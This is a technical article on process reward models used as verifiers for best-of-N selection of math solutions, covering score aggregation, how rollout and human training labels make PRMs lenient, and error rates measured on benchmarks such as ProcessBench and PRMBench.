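# Limits of process reward models as verifiers on problems a model rarely solves

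## What process reward models do and how best-of-N uses them

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a worked solution to a problem. Researchers build PRMs mostly for mathematics, where a language model's solution has many steps and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. The simplest use of a PRM is to choose among several solutions to the same problem. A language model can write many different solutions because it picks each piece of its text partly at random. In best-of-N sampling, the model that writes the solutions (the generator) produces N of them, the PRM scores them all, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one.

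Selection should help most on problems the generator rarely solves, because a single attempt at them will nearly always fail. But wrong solutions to these problems far outnumber correct ones, so if a PRM approves even a modest share of the wrong ones, most of the solutions it approves may be wrong. How much this matters depends on how often PRMs approve wrong solutions, and why. Most published measurements come from small open models working on school-competition or olympiad problems, so they may not hold for the strongest current systems.

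### One problem, five solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that much of the later work builds on, gives this example. Alice and Bob each have a bag holding five balls, one each of blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, then Bob moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? The answer is 1/3, because after Alice's move Bob has six balls, two of them in the colour she gave him, and returning either one restores the match. The generator, a fine-tuned GPT-4, got this right in 18.5% of its attempts.

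Suppose it makes five attempts. Solution A below condenses a wrong solution from the paper. The other four, and all the scores, are invented for illustration.

- A counts 5 × 6 = 30 ways to move the balls, notes that the same colour must travel both ways, counts five ways for that to happen "because there are five colours", and answers 1/6.
- B begins like A but counts ten ways, since Bob has two balls of the right colour each time, and answers 1/3.
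- C assumes that Bob must return the very ball he received, and answers 1/6.
- D multiplies 1/5 by 1/6 and answers 1/30.
- E decides that one colour in five will match, and answers 1/5.

| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 (wrong) | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | 1/3 (correct) | 0.98, 0.95, 0.80, 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
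| C | 1/6 (wrong) | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| D | 1/30 (wrong) | 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E | 1/5 (wrong) | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, and the last three columns show the usual ways of computing it. Using the product or the minimum selects A, so the user receives a wrong answer. Using the last step selects B by a narrow margin. The PRM does well on C, D and E, but one score that is too high, the 0.90 for A's miscounted third step, is enough to make the product and minimum select the wrong answer. The real PRM missed the same error. Lightman and colleagues remark that the claim looks reasonable at first because there are indeed five colours.

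### Combining the step scores

Whether to multiply the step scores or take their minimum depends on what a step score means. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes PRM labels as judgements of whether a step is correct, but a correct step may not bring the solution closer to an answer. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues define their solution score. The minimum instead rates a solution by its worst step. In their experiments, the two methods performed almost equally, solving 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, though they note that the product slightly penalises long solutions. For example, five steps at 0.97 each multiply to 0.86, while twenty multiply to 0.54.

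Many later PRMs are instead trained on labels from rollouts, which are completions sampled from a partial solution to see whether they reach the right answer. Their scores therefore estimate the chance of eventual success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call such a model a value model and argue that its scores should not be multiplied, because each one already estimates whether the whole solution will succeed. With eight samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model from their team at Alibaba, they found that the last-step score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts. The product and the minimum of the step scores worked better for PRMs trained on human labels or on another language model's judgements. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had already reported much the same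 pattern.

In practice, papers combine step scores in different ways. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which introduced a widely used set of rollout labels, takes the minimum. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained as correct-or-incorrect classifiers and the minimum for those that output unrestricted numbers, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the final step's score throughout. Best-of-N figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even for the same PRM. Zhang and colleagues also concede that using only a PRM's last score is rather different from using it to check steps.

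PRMs also differ in how they produce a score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative PRMs, which output a number directly, from generative ones, which write a verdict on each step, usually after some reasoning. The probability a generative PRM assigns to the word "correct" can serve as its step score, so the selection procedure stays the same.

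### Outcome reward models and votes

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, so in the example each solution would have a single number instead of a list of step scores. Its training labels normally record only whether the final answer was right. These labels are easy to produce because a program can compare answers, but a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning also gets a positive label.

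A majority vote returns the most common answer and uses no reward model. In this example it returns 1/6, which has two of the five votes. A score-weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer. With product scores, 1/6 totals 1.22 and 1/3 totals 0.72, so the wrong answer wins again, as it does with minimum or last-step scores. When the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one, drawing more samples makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. A weighted vote can still return the right answer if correct solutions score enough higher than wrong ones to make up for having fewer votes. Best-of-N ignores how often each answer appears, which helps when correct solutions are rare, but a single wrong solution with too high a score can make it fail.

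Results on which method is better are mixed. In *Math-Shepherd*, weighted voting scored about one percentage point higher than best-of-N on MATH500, a set of 500 school-competition problems, and about one point lower on GSM8K, an easier grade-school set. Zhang and colleagues reported averages over seven benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. A plain majority vote scored 66.2%, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on human labels scored 64.9%, and their own improved PRM of the same size scored 67.6%. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) derives that the best rule in theory is a weighted vote in which poor solutions get negative weights, so that they count against their answers.

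### The 2023 comparison

The case for scoring steps rests largely on work by Lightman and colleagues. They paid people to read GPT-4 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of school-competition problems, and to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of those solutions are wrong because the team picked ones that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They then compared three ways of choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. They report that choosing by PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the corresponding figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

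This first comparison wasn't controlled, because the two reward models had different training data. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second one with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers and training every small reward model on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2022) had found little difference between the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the small amount of step supervision in the earlier study.

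When the test set was split into fifths by difficulty, the PRM beat the outcome reward model in every fifth, and extra samples helped most in the hardest one. One of the paper's examples, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, had a pass rate of 0.1%, or about two correct solutions in 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. That example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that selection can work when correct solutions are rare. The conditions were favourable, though, because the PRM had been trained on human labels for solutions from the same generator.

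### Counting errors

The probability that one sampled solution to a given problem is correct is called pass@1, or *p*. Coverage, or pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N samples is correct. For a single problem with independent samples, it equals $1-(1-p)^N$. The coloured-ball problem, with *p* = 0.185, has a coverage of 64% with five samples and 98% with twenty. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) averages coverage over whole benchmarks. From N samples of which C are correct, it estimates pass@k for each problem as $1-\binom{N-C}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$, which is one minus the chance that k samples drawn from the N are all wrong. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Coverage is also an upper limit on the accuracy of best-of-N, which can only return a correct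 solution if one was sampled.

The remaining terms need a verifier that says yes or no. A PRM becomes one if its user sets a threshold and approves every solution that scores above it. Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions to one problem, with these results:

| | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Rejected | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

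The estimated pass@1 is 20%. The false positive rate (α) is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier approves, which is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate (β) is the share of correct solutions that it rejects, which is 2 out of 20, also 10%. Precision is the share of approved solutions that are correct, which is 18 out of 26, or 69%. It depends on *p* and both error rates.

Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring solution without applying a threshold. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which compares candidates to pick the best, from verification, which accepts or rejects each one on its own. The two are closely connected, because if any solution clears the verification threshold, the top-ranked one does too. If scores above the threshold carried no further information, the chance that the top-ranked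 solution is correct would be roughly the precision, meaning the share of accepted solutions that are correct. A PRM therefore has to rank well among the solutions it already scores highly, which is harder than rejecting the obviously bad ones.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

The literature uses "false positive" in two ways. Stroebl and colleagues, who study computer programs checked by unit tests, use it for a wrong solution that passes the verifier. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, use it for a solution with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning. Lightman and colleagues use it both ways in one paper. Below, "false positive" means a wrong solution that the verifier approves, and "right answer with flawed reasoning" refers to the second case.

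The rates are even harder to compare, because their denominators differ too. Wang and colleagues divide the number of solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning by the number of all solutions with right answers. The "false positive rate" of Stroebl and colleagues is in effect the share of wrong programs among those that pass the tests. Suppose that 3 of the 20 correct solutions in the table above reached their answer by bad reasoning. The "false positive rate" for the same 100 solutions is then 10% if it means α, 15% as Wang and colleagues define it, and 31% as Stroebl and colleagues do. In their theoretical model, Stroebl and colleagues use clearer terms: soundness, which is 1 − α, and completeness, which is 1 − β. They put soundness at 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B's programs on the coding benchmark HumanEval+, so α is 25%. The meaning of "precision" varies as well, and Brown and colleagues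 use it loosely for how often a method can pick out the correct samples.

Most experiments count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the reference. If a PRM rejects a solution with the right answer because of a real mistake in the reasoning, the rejection counts as a false negative, even though PRMs are designed to catch such mistakes.

### The edge of ability

A problem is at the edge of a particular generator's ability when the generator's pass@1 on it is low but above zero. At zero, no selection method can help. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) estimated a PaLM 2 model's pass@1 on MATH test problems from 2,048 samples per problem, then used the estimates to sort the problems into five equal groups. These groups predicted the value of extra computation better than the dataset's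 own difficulty ratings. A problem with no successes in 2,048 samples could still have a pass@1 of around 0.1%.

The drawback of equal groups is that every generator gets a "hardest fifth", however easy the test is for it. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) uses fixed bands instead and calls a problem hard if pass@1 is at most 10%. Its stated reason is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct already has a pass@1 above 80% on 76.2% of the MATH500 problems.

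The problems that leading models rarely solve change quickly. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 78.2% of a MATH test subset when a PRM trained on human labels chose among 1,860 samples per problem. By early 2025, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 87.1% on MATH with a majority vote over eight samples, in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The problems that leading models rarely solve are now much harder than those in benchmarks of this kind, and an error rate measured on MATH with a small generator may not hold for them.

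## How training labels teach a model to approve wrong steps

A PRM learns to score steps from solutions whose steps are already labelled. Most of these labels come from people who read the steps or from rollouts, according to the review of earlier work in *LeanPRM* (2026). Formal checkers such as Z3 and Isabelle are a newer source. Both human and rollout labels could teach a PRM to approve wrong steps, but the evidence is much stronger for rollouts. Researchers have compared rollout labels with human judgements, corrected some of the mistakes and measured the improvement. The suspected problem with human labels is that good steps far outnumber bad ones, but tests so far haven't settled whether this matters.

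### Mostly good steps from mostly wrong solutions

In the PRM800K dataset from Lightman and colleagues, only 14.2% of the solutions are correct, but 73.1% of the labelled steps are.

The collection procedure explains most of this. In the phase that produced about 95% of the labels, the team mostly picked wrong solutions and labelled each one only up to its first bad step. A solution that first goes wrong at step eight therefore contributes seven acceptable steps and one bad one. In a smaller early phase, labellers judged several alternative continuations at each point, and 85.1% of the solutions were correct but only 58.6% of the steps were.

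The skew is larger if neutral steps count as acceptable. *Athena* (2025), a paper on PRMs for problems with images, gives a slightly different count for PRM800K, with 76% of steps good, 12% neutral and 12% bad, so treating neutral as good makes the ratio 88 to 12. Human labels aren't perfect either. To join the project, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a screening test, and they had the final answer but no reference solution when labelling.

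### What cross-entropy does with the skew

Most PRMs learn by minimising cross-entropy separately for each step. If a step has label $y$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) and the PRM gives it score $r$, the loss is

$$-\left[\,y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right].$$

When a PRM cannot distinguish between the steps in a group, it gives them all the same score $r$. If a share $q$ of them are good, their average loss is $-q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r)$, which is lowest at $r=q$. So when a PRM trained on PRM800K cannot distinguish valid steps from invalid ones, it minimizes its loss by scoring them all at about 0.73, or 0.88 if neutral steps count as good. Both scores pass a threshold of 0.5.

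The same reasoning applies when the PRM has some evidence about a step. If 73.1% of steps are labelled good, the odds start at 2.7 to 1 in the step's favour, so a warning sign must be more than 2.7 times as common in bad steps as in good ones to bring the score below 0.5. If the split is 88 to 12, the sign must be more than seven times as common. An obvious arithmetic slip would be a strong enough sign, but a subtle mistake in a plausible step, like the miscounted colours in the ball problem, might not be.

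In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose this combination of skewed labels and cross-entropy as a cause of PRMs' leniency. They suggest the labels are skewed partly because a single mistake makes a solution wrong even if many of its steps are correct, which fits PRM800K well. They also suggest that correct question-and-answer pairs are easier to collect from open data, but this doesn't fit PRM800K, because its solutions came from OpenAI's own generator.

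The skew alone may do little harm to best-of-N. A score of 0.73 is accurate if 73% of similar steps are good. If the skew raised the log-odds of every step by the same amount, a user could compensate with a higher threshold, and a ranking by last-step or minimum score would not change. The skew would damage those rankings only if it had some further effect, such as leaving the PRM with too few bad examples to learn what subtle mistakes look like.

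Agrawal and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether class imbalance is the cause. They further trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM, on matched pairs of one good and one bad step, so that the two classes were equally common. With cross-entropy, the share of wrong steps it approved on the benchmark PRMBench fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. With a loss that compares the two steps in a pair, it fell to 61.8%. If imbalance were the main cause, balanced data should have helped more. But a short extra round of training may not undo what a model has already learned, and this PRM originally learned from filtered rollout labels, not PRM800K.

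Two other experiments give the imbalance theory little support. *Athena* varied how many times each solution containing an error appeared in the training data. Best-of-8 accuracy on a visual mathematics benchmark was 74.8% when each appeared once, 75.2% when each appeared twice or five times, and 74.9% at ten times. In small-scale experiments, Lightman and colleagues found that labelling mostly convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random, despite the imbalance this created. Which mistakes get labelled may matter more than the ratio of good steps to bad. Imbalance is a plausible explanation of leniency, but no experiment has isolated its effect yet.

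### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* labels steps automatically. The method needs only a problem with a known answer and a solution split into steps. A language model called the completer writes several rollouts, or continuations of the solution, from each step, and a program checks their final answers. The "hard" label marks a step as good if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, while the "soft" label is the fraction that do. *Math-Shepherd* used eight rollouts per step from LLemma-7B, a small mathematics model, to label about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

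The paper defines a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". Unlike the step's validity, that potential depends on which model continues from the step.

The completer may have almost no chance of reaching the right answer from a valid step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. It may also reach the right answer after a wrong step by correcting the mistake, ignoring it, making another that cancels it, or guessing.

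*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution to the problem of adding the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly finds 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. If a completer later factored 481, it would still get the right answer, 40, and the hard rule would label the false claim good.

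### The arithmetic of eight rollouts

Let $v$ be the probability that one rollout from a given step reaches the right answer. With eight independent rollouts and the hard rule,

$$P(\text{good label})=1-(1-v)^8.$$

Whether the step is valid appears nowhere in this formula. It matters only through its effect on $v$.

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Step gets a good label | Step gets a bad label |
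|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 66% |
| 10% | 57% | 43% |
| 20% | 83% | 17% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Suppose a step is labeled good if at least one of eight completions from it succeeds. A valid step from which the completer succeeds 5% of the time then gets a bad label 66% of the time, because $0.95^8\approx0.66$. A wrong step from which the completer succeeds 20% of the time gets a good label 83% of the time, because $1-0.8^8\approx0.83$.

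When the completer rarely succeeds, valid steps often get bad labels. Before the first step, $v$ is the completer's pass@1 on the problem. If that is 1%, a harmless opening such as "let *x* be the number of coins" leaves it at about 1%, and the step gets a bad label 92% of the time. The chance of success usually rises as a correct solution nears its end, so early steps are mislabeled most often. Even if the completer has a 20% chance of success from every step, five valid steps all get good labels only about 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues, like some other teams, also delete every step after the first bad label. If that label is wrong, the PRM is trained on a valid step marked as the point of failure, and not on the valid steps that followed.

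Wrong steps get good labels for different reasons on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, a capable completer can often correct the error. On hard ones, corrections should be rarer, but sound reasoning also succeeds less often, so luck accounts for a larger share of the right answers. Suppose the answer is a small whole number that the completer guesses 5% of the time, regardless of the earlier steps. A wrong step then gets a good label 34% of the time, as often as a valid step with a 5% chance of success, so the label provides no information about whether the step is valid. When Zhang and colleagues checked right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct by hand, they found flawed reasoning more often on harder problem sets, as this account predicts.

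Using more rollouts mislabels fewer valid steps as bad but more wrong steps as good. With 32 rollouts instead of eight, the valid step with a 5% success rate gets a bad label only 19% of the time, but the wrong step with a 20% success rate gets a good label 99.9% of the time. A stricter rule has the opposite effect. If a good label requires two successes out of eight, the wrong step's chance of getting one falls from 83% to 50%, while the valid step's chance of a bad label rises from 66% to 94%. No choice of rollout count or threshold will fix both errors unless valid steps reliably have higher success rates than wrong ones.

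### How rollout labels compare with human ones

*Math-Shepherd* compared the hard rule's labels with hand labels on 160 steps from grade-school problems and found 86% agreement, using four rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter completer. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which the paper attributes to wrong steps getting good labels, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The 86% figure also comes from easy problems and a completer far larger than the 7-billion-parameter model that labelled the actual dataset.

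Agreement was much lower, between 61% and 67%, when Xie and colleagues compared hard-rule labels with human labels from PRM800K, which covers harder problems. They used seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest did slightly worse than the smallest. One possible reason is that a stronger completer fails less often after valid steps but also recovers more often from wrong ones.

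*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that labels that placed the first mistake too early, and so marked a valid step as bad, clustered on problems the completer rarely solved. The paper tested four small open completers on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, if there is one. It used eight rollouts per step and estimated each completer's pass@1 on every problem from 16 samples.

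With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, labels that placed the mistake too late clustered on problems the model usually solved, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its ability to correct errors. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were spread more evenly. Some flawed solutions had every step labeled good. They made up a much smaller share of all solutions labeled this way when the completer's pass@1 was at least 75%. So although the completer corrects errors most often on easy problems, a solution with only good labels is least trustworthy on hard ones. Many of these flawed solutions presumably reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, because a rollout from the last step can change little.

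The best evidence that bad labels make a PRM lenient comes from correcting the labels. Xie and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter language model read the successful rollouts and discount any that explicitly corrected the step being labelled. Agreement with human labels rose to between 67% and 69%, but about a third of the labels were still wrong. They then trained two PRMs on 128,000 solutions, one with the original labels and one with the corrected ones.

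On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM found the first mistake rose from 33.2% to 55.6%. On its olympiad-level problems, from OlympiadBench, it rose from 12.6% to 22.5%. The share of correct olympiad solutions the PRM accepted barely changed, from 60.1% to 61.2%, so it had not simply become stricter. Best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as generator, rose from 71.5% to 74.7%, though a majority vote still did better at 75.8%. Part of the gain may come from the second model's own knowledge of mathematics. Even so, this experiment tests the effect of the labels by changing them, and no one has tested the imbalance theory that directly.

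### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on labels from humans, from rollouts, and from a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked each step directly. The judge and the rollouts labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The table gives results on the easiest and one of the hardest parts of ProcessBench. In each pair, the first figure is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the PRM correctly located the first mistake, and the second is the percentage of correct solutions it accepted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over all four parts.

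| Source of labels | Solutions | Grade school: mistakes found / correct accepted | OlympiadBench: mistakes found / correct accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 46.4 / 95.9 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 62.3 / 91.2 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 44.0 / 99.0 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 56.5 |

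The human-labeled dataset gave the best average, even though it was the smallest and covers only MATH problems. With Qwen's own data, rollout labels beat judge labels on grade-school problems but did much worse on olympiad ones. On the olympiad problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels rejected nearly 60% of fully correct solutions, as would be expected if many valid steps on hard problems had bad labels in training. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data instead accepted almost all correct solutions but found hardly any mistakes. Rollout labels can therefore make a PRM too strict or too lenient, and the comparison doesn't show what determines which. These figures also don't measure how often a PRM approves a wrong solution outright, because flagging the wrong step also counts as a failure to find the mistake.

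Best-of-8 selection gave nearly the reverse order. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels scored 65.9%, the one trained on judge labels 65.3% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. The differences are small, but one would expect this order because best-of-N tests usually score only whether the final answer is right, and rollout labels predict the same thing. A PRM can do well on such a test without being good at finding invalid steps.

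Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. Their filter keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first mistake is, or that there is none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. Training on these gave a much better ProcessBench score than training on all the rollout labels, and roughly the same score as training on the judge labels, with less than half the data. Best-of-8 results hardly changed. The team later filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and used them to train the 7-billion-parameter PRM it released, which had an average F1 of 73.5.

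They also tested stricter rules for a good label, requiring anywhere from more than one to more than seven successes in eight rollouts. On the unfiltered 3 million solutions, results got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend calling a step bad only when all eight rollouts fail. On their data, labelling valid steps bad seems to have done more harm than labelling extra wrong steps good. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues instead that steps labelled good after very few successes are often wrong steps that the completer happened to recover from, and that they harm training. That paper studies problems with images, and the best rule probably depends on whether steps with one success in eight are mostly valid steps on hard problems or mostly wrong steps that the completer repaired.

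The PRM trained with the agreement filter outperformed the judge on the olympiad part of ProcessBench. It found the first mistake in 55.7% of flawed solutions, while the judge, used directly, found it in 38.7%. But a wrong step is still labeled good if the judge misses the mistake and one rollout reaches the right answer anyway. The filter probably also removes a disproportionate number of hard problems, because rollout labels often place the first mistake too early on those problems and the judge may disagree. That would leave the PRM with the fewest reliable examples of the problems where selection could help most.

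## How often wrong steps and solutions are approved on hard problems

To predict how well best-of-N will work on a hard problem, we would want to know α, the share of wrong solutions the PRM approves, on problems the generator rarely solves. Published benchmarks mostly measure related quantities instead, such as how often a PRM finds the first mistake in a solution or recognises individual wrong steps. Scores on these benchmarks fall as problems get harder, but it is less clear that α rises, because a PRM can also get worse by rejecting more correct solutions.

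### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which supplied several of the results above, tests whether a verifier can find the first mistake in a solution or tell that there is none. Its problems come from four existing test sets, with 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The problems from the last two are mostly olympiad-level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and the team picked equal numbers with right and wrong final answers.

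Experts with doctoral-level mathematics then marked the first wrong step, with access to a reference solution. Three experts had to agree on each solution, and if the first three didn't, the team added up to two more. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed some of the hardest problems. The first three experts had agreed on only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained.

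The table shows how some PRMs and two ordinary language models prompted as critics did on each set. As in the earlier ProcessBench table, each pair gives the percentage of first mistakes located, then the percentage of correct solutions accepted.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 32.4 / 91.7 | 18.0 / 82.0 | 15.0 / 71.1 | 14.2 / 73.0 |
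| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 / 82.9 | 43.8 / 69.2 | 17.9 / 31.9 | 14.0 / 41.9 |
| Qwen 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 62.8 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 36.6 / 90.9 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 88.9 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 |

Every verifier in the table finds fewer mistakes on the olympiad sets than on GSM8K, and the drop is largest for the PRMs. This drop doesn't by itself show that α rises with difficulty, because a flawed solution rejected at the wrong step also counts as a miss. Skywork-PRM-7B rejects about two thirds of the *correct* OlympiadBench solutions, so it presumably rejects many of the flawed ones too, but at the wrong step. Flawed solutions are also longer on OlympiadBench, averaging 8.9 steps compared with 5.3 on GSM8K, which leaves more room for a false alarm before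 the real mistake.

A badly chosen threshold explains only part of Skywork's drop. Zheng and colleagues had set the threshold to suit GSM8K, but choosing the best one for OlympiadBench raised the F1 score there only from 22.9 to 27.1. Subtracting the first figure in each pair from 100% gives an upper limit on the share of flawed solutions approved. The PRM trained on PRM800K located the first mistake in 29.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, so it approved at most 70.2% of them, and the true figure could be much lower.

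Results from 2026 show the same pattern. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (April 2026), a PRM trained on rollout labels had an F1 of 35.2 on GSM8K and 38.8 on MATH, but only 17.9 on OlympiadBench and 18.9 on Omni-MATH. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (May 2026) reports better scores for prompted language models. Its method changes the verifier's internal activations as it checks a solution. With this method, Qwen3-8B reached an overall F1 of 72.3, just above the 71.6 of the larger, unmodified Qwen3-14B. Both scores are well below the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues measured for o1-mini.

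### Planted mistakes

*PRMBench* has a label for every step, so it gives separate error rates for correct and wrong steps. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built it by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain mistakes. They used a different prompt for each kind of mistake, such as contradicting an earlier step, using a theorem where it doesn't apply, leaving out a condition, or altering a true statement just enough to make it false. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 labelled steps. An average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the edits to be valid.

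Agrawal and colleagues tabulate the two rates for several models. Qwen-PRM-7B in their table is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and ThinkPRM and GenPRM are generative PRMs.

| Model | Correct steps recognised | Wrong steps recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% |

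The first row matches the 69.3% approval rate for wrong steps given earlier, but not all PRMs are lenient. GenPRM-7B catches far more of the wrong steps but also rejects nearly half of the correct ones. It has the lowest overall benchmark score of these five, 50.5, on a measure meant to offset a bias in either direction. The best model that Song and colleagues tested, Gemini-2-Thinking, scored 68.8, and people scored 83.8.

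These rates have two limitations. PRM800K's problems come from MATH, so PRMBench tests subtle mistakes but not hard problems. Also, some of the steps labelled as errors aren't mathematically wrong. Two of the categories cover redundant steps and circular reasoning, and Song and colleagues note that redundant steps don't affect correctness. By their averages, these two categories supply about 27% of all the steps labelled as errors. Qwen-PRM-7B did worst on them, scoring 49.0 on redundancy and 55.1 on circularity, against 71.8 on steps that contradict established facts. The 30.7% therefore probably understates how well it detects real mistakes in this kind of solution.

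### From wrong steps to wrong solutions

Best-of-N selects whole solutions, so these step rates have to be turned into solution rates. The simplest way is to assume that the PRM approves a solution only if every step passes, and that its errors on different steps are independent. Let $s$ be the share of correct steps that pass and $a$ the share of wrong steps that pass. A solution with $n$ steps, $k$ of them wrong, then passes with probability

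$$P(\text{approved})=s^{\,n-k}\,a^{\,k}.$$

Qwen-PRM-7B approves a correct step with probability $s=0.954$ and a wrong step with probability $a=0.693$. For a 20-step solution, it approves every step $0.954^{20}\approx39\%$ of the time if all the steps are correct, and $0.954^{19}\times0.693\approx28\%$ of the time if one is wrong.

| Wrong steps out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
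| Chance of approval | 39% | 28% | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |

On these assumptions, a PRM that recognises over 95% of correct steps would reject most correct 20-step solutions. A solution with $k$ wrong steps is $(a/s)^k$ times as likely to pass as a correct solution of the same length, whatever that length is. For a single wrong step this ratio is 0.73, so a correct solution is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass as one with a single mistake. Approval is therefore very weak evidence that a solution is correct if correct solutions are rare to begin with.

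GenPRM-7B does slightly better by this measure, since a correct solution is twice as likely to pass as one with a single mistake. But it would approve only about two in a million correct 20-step solutions, so a user would need a much lower threshold for it to approve anything.

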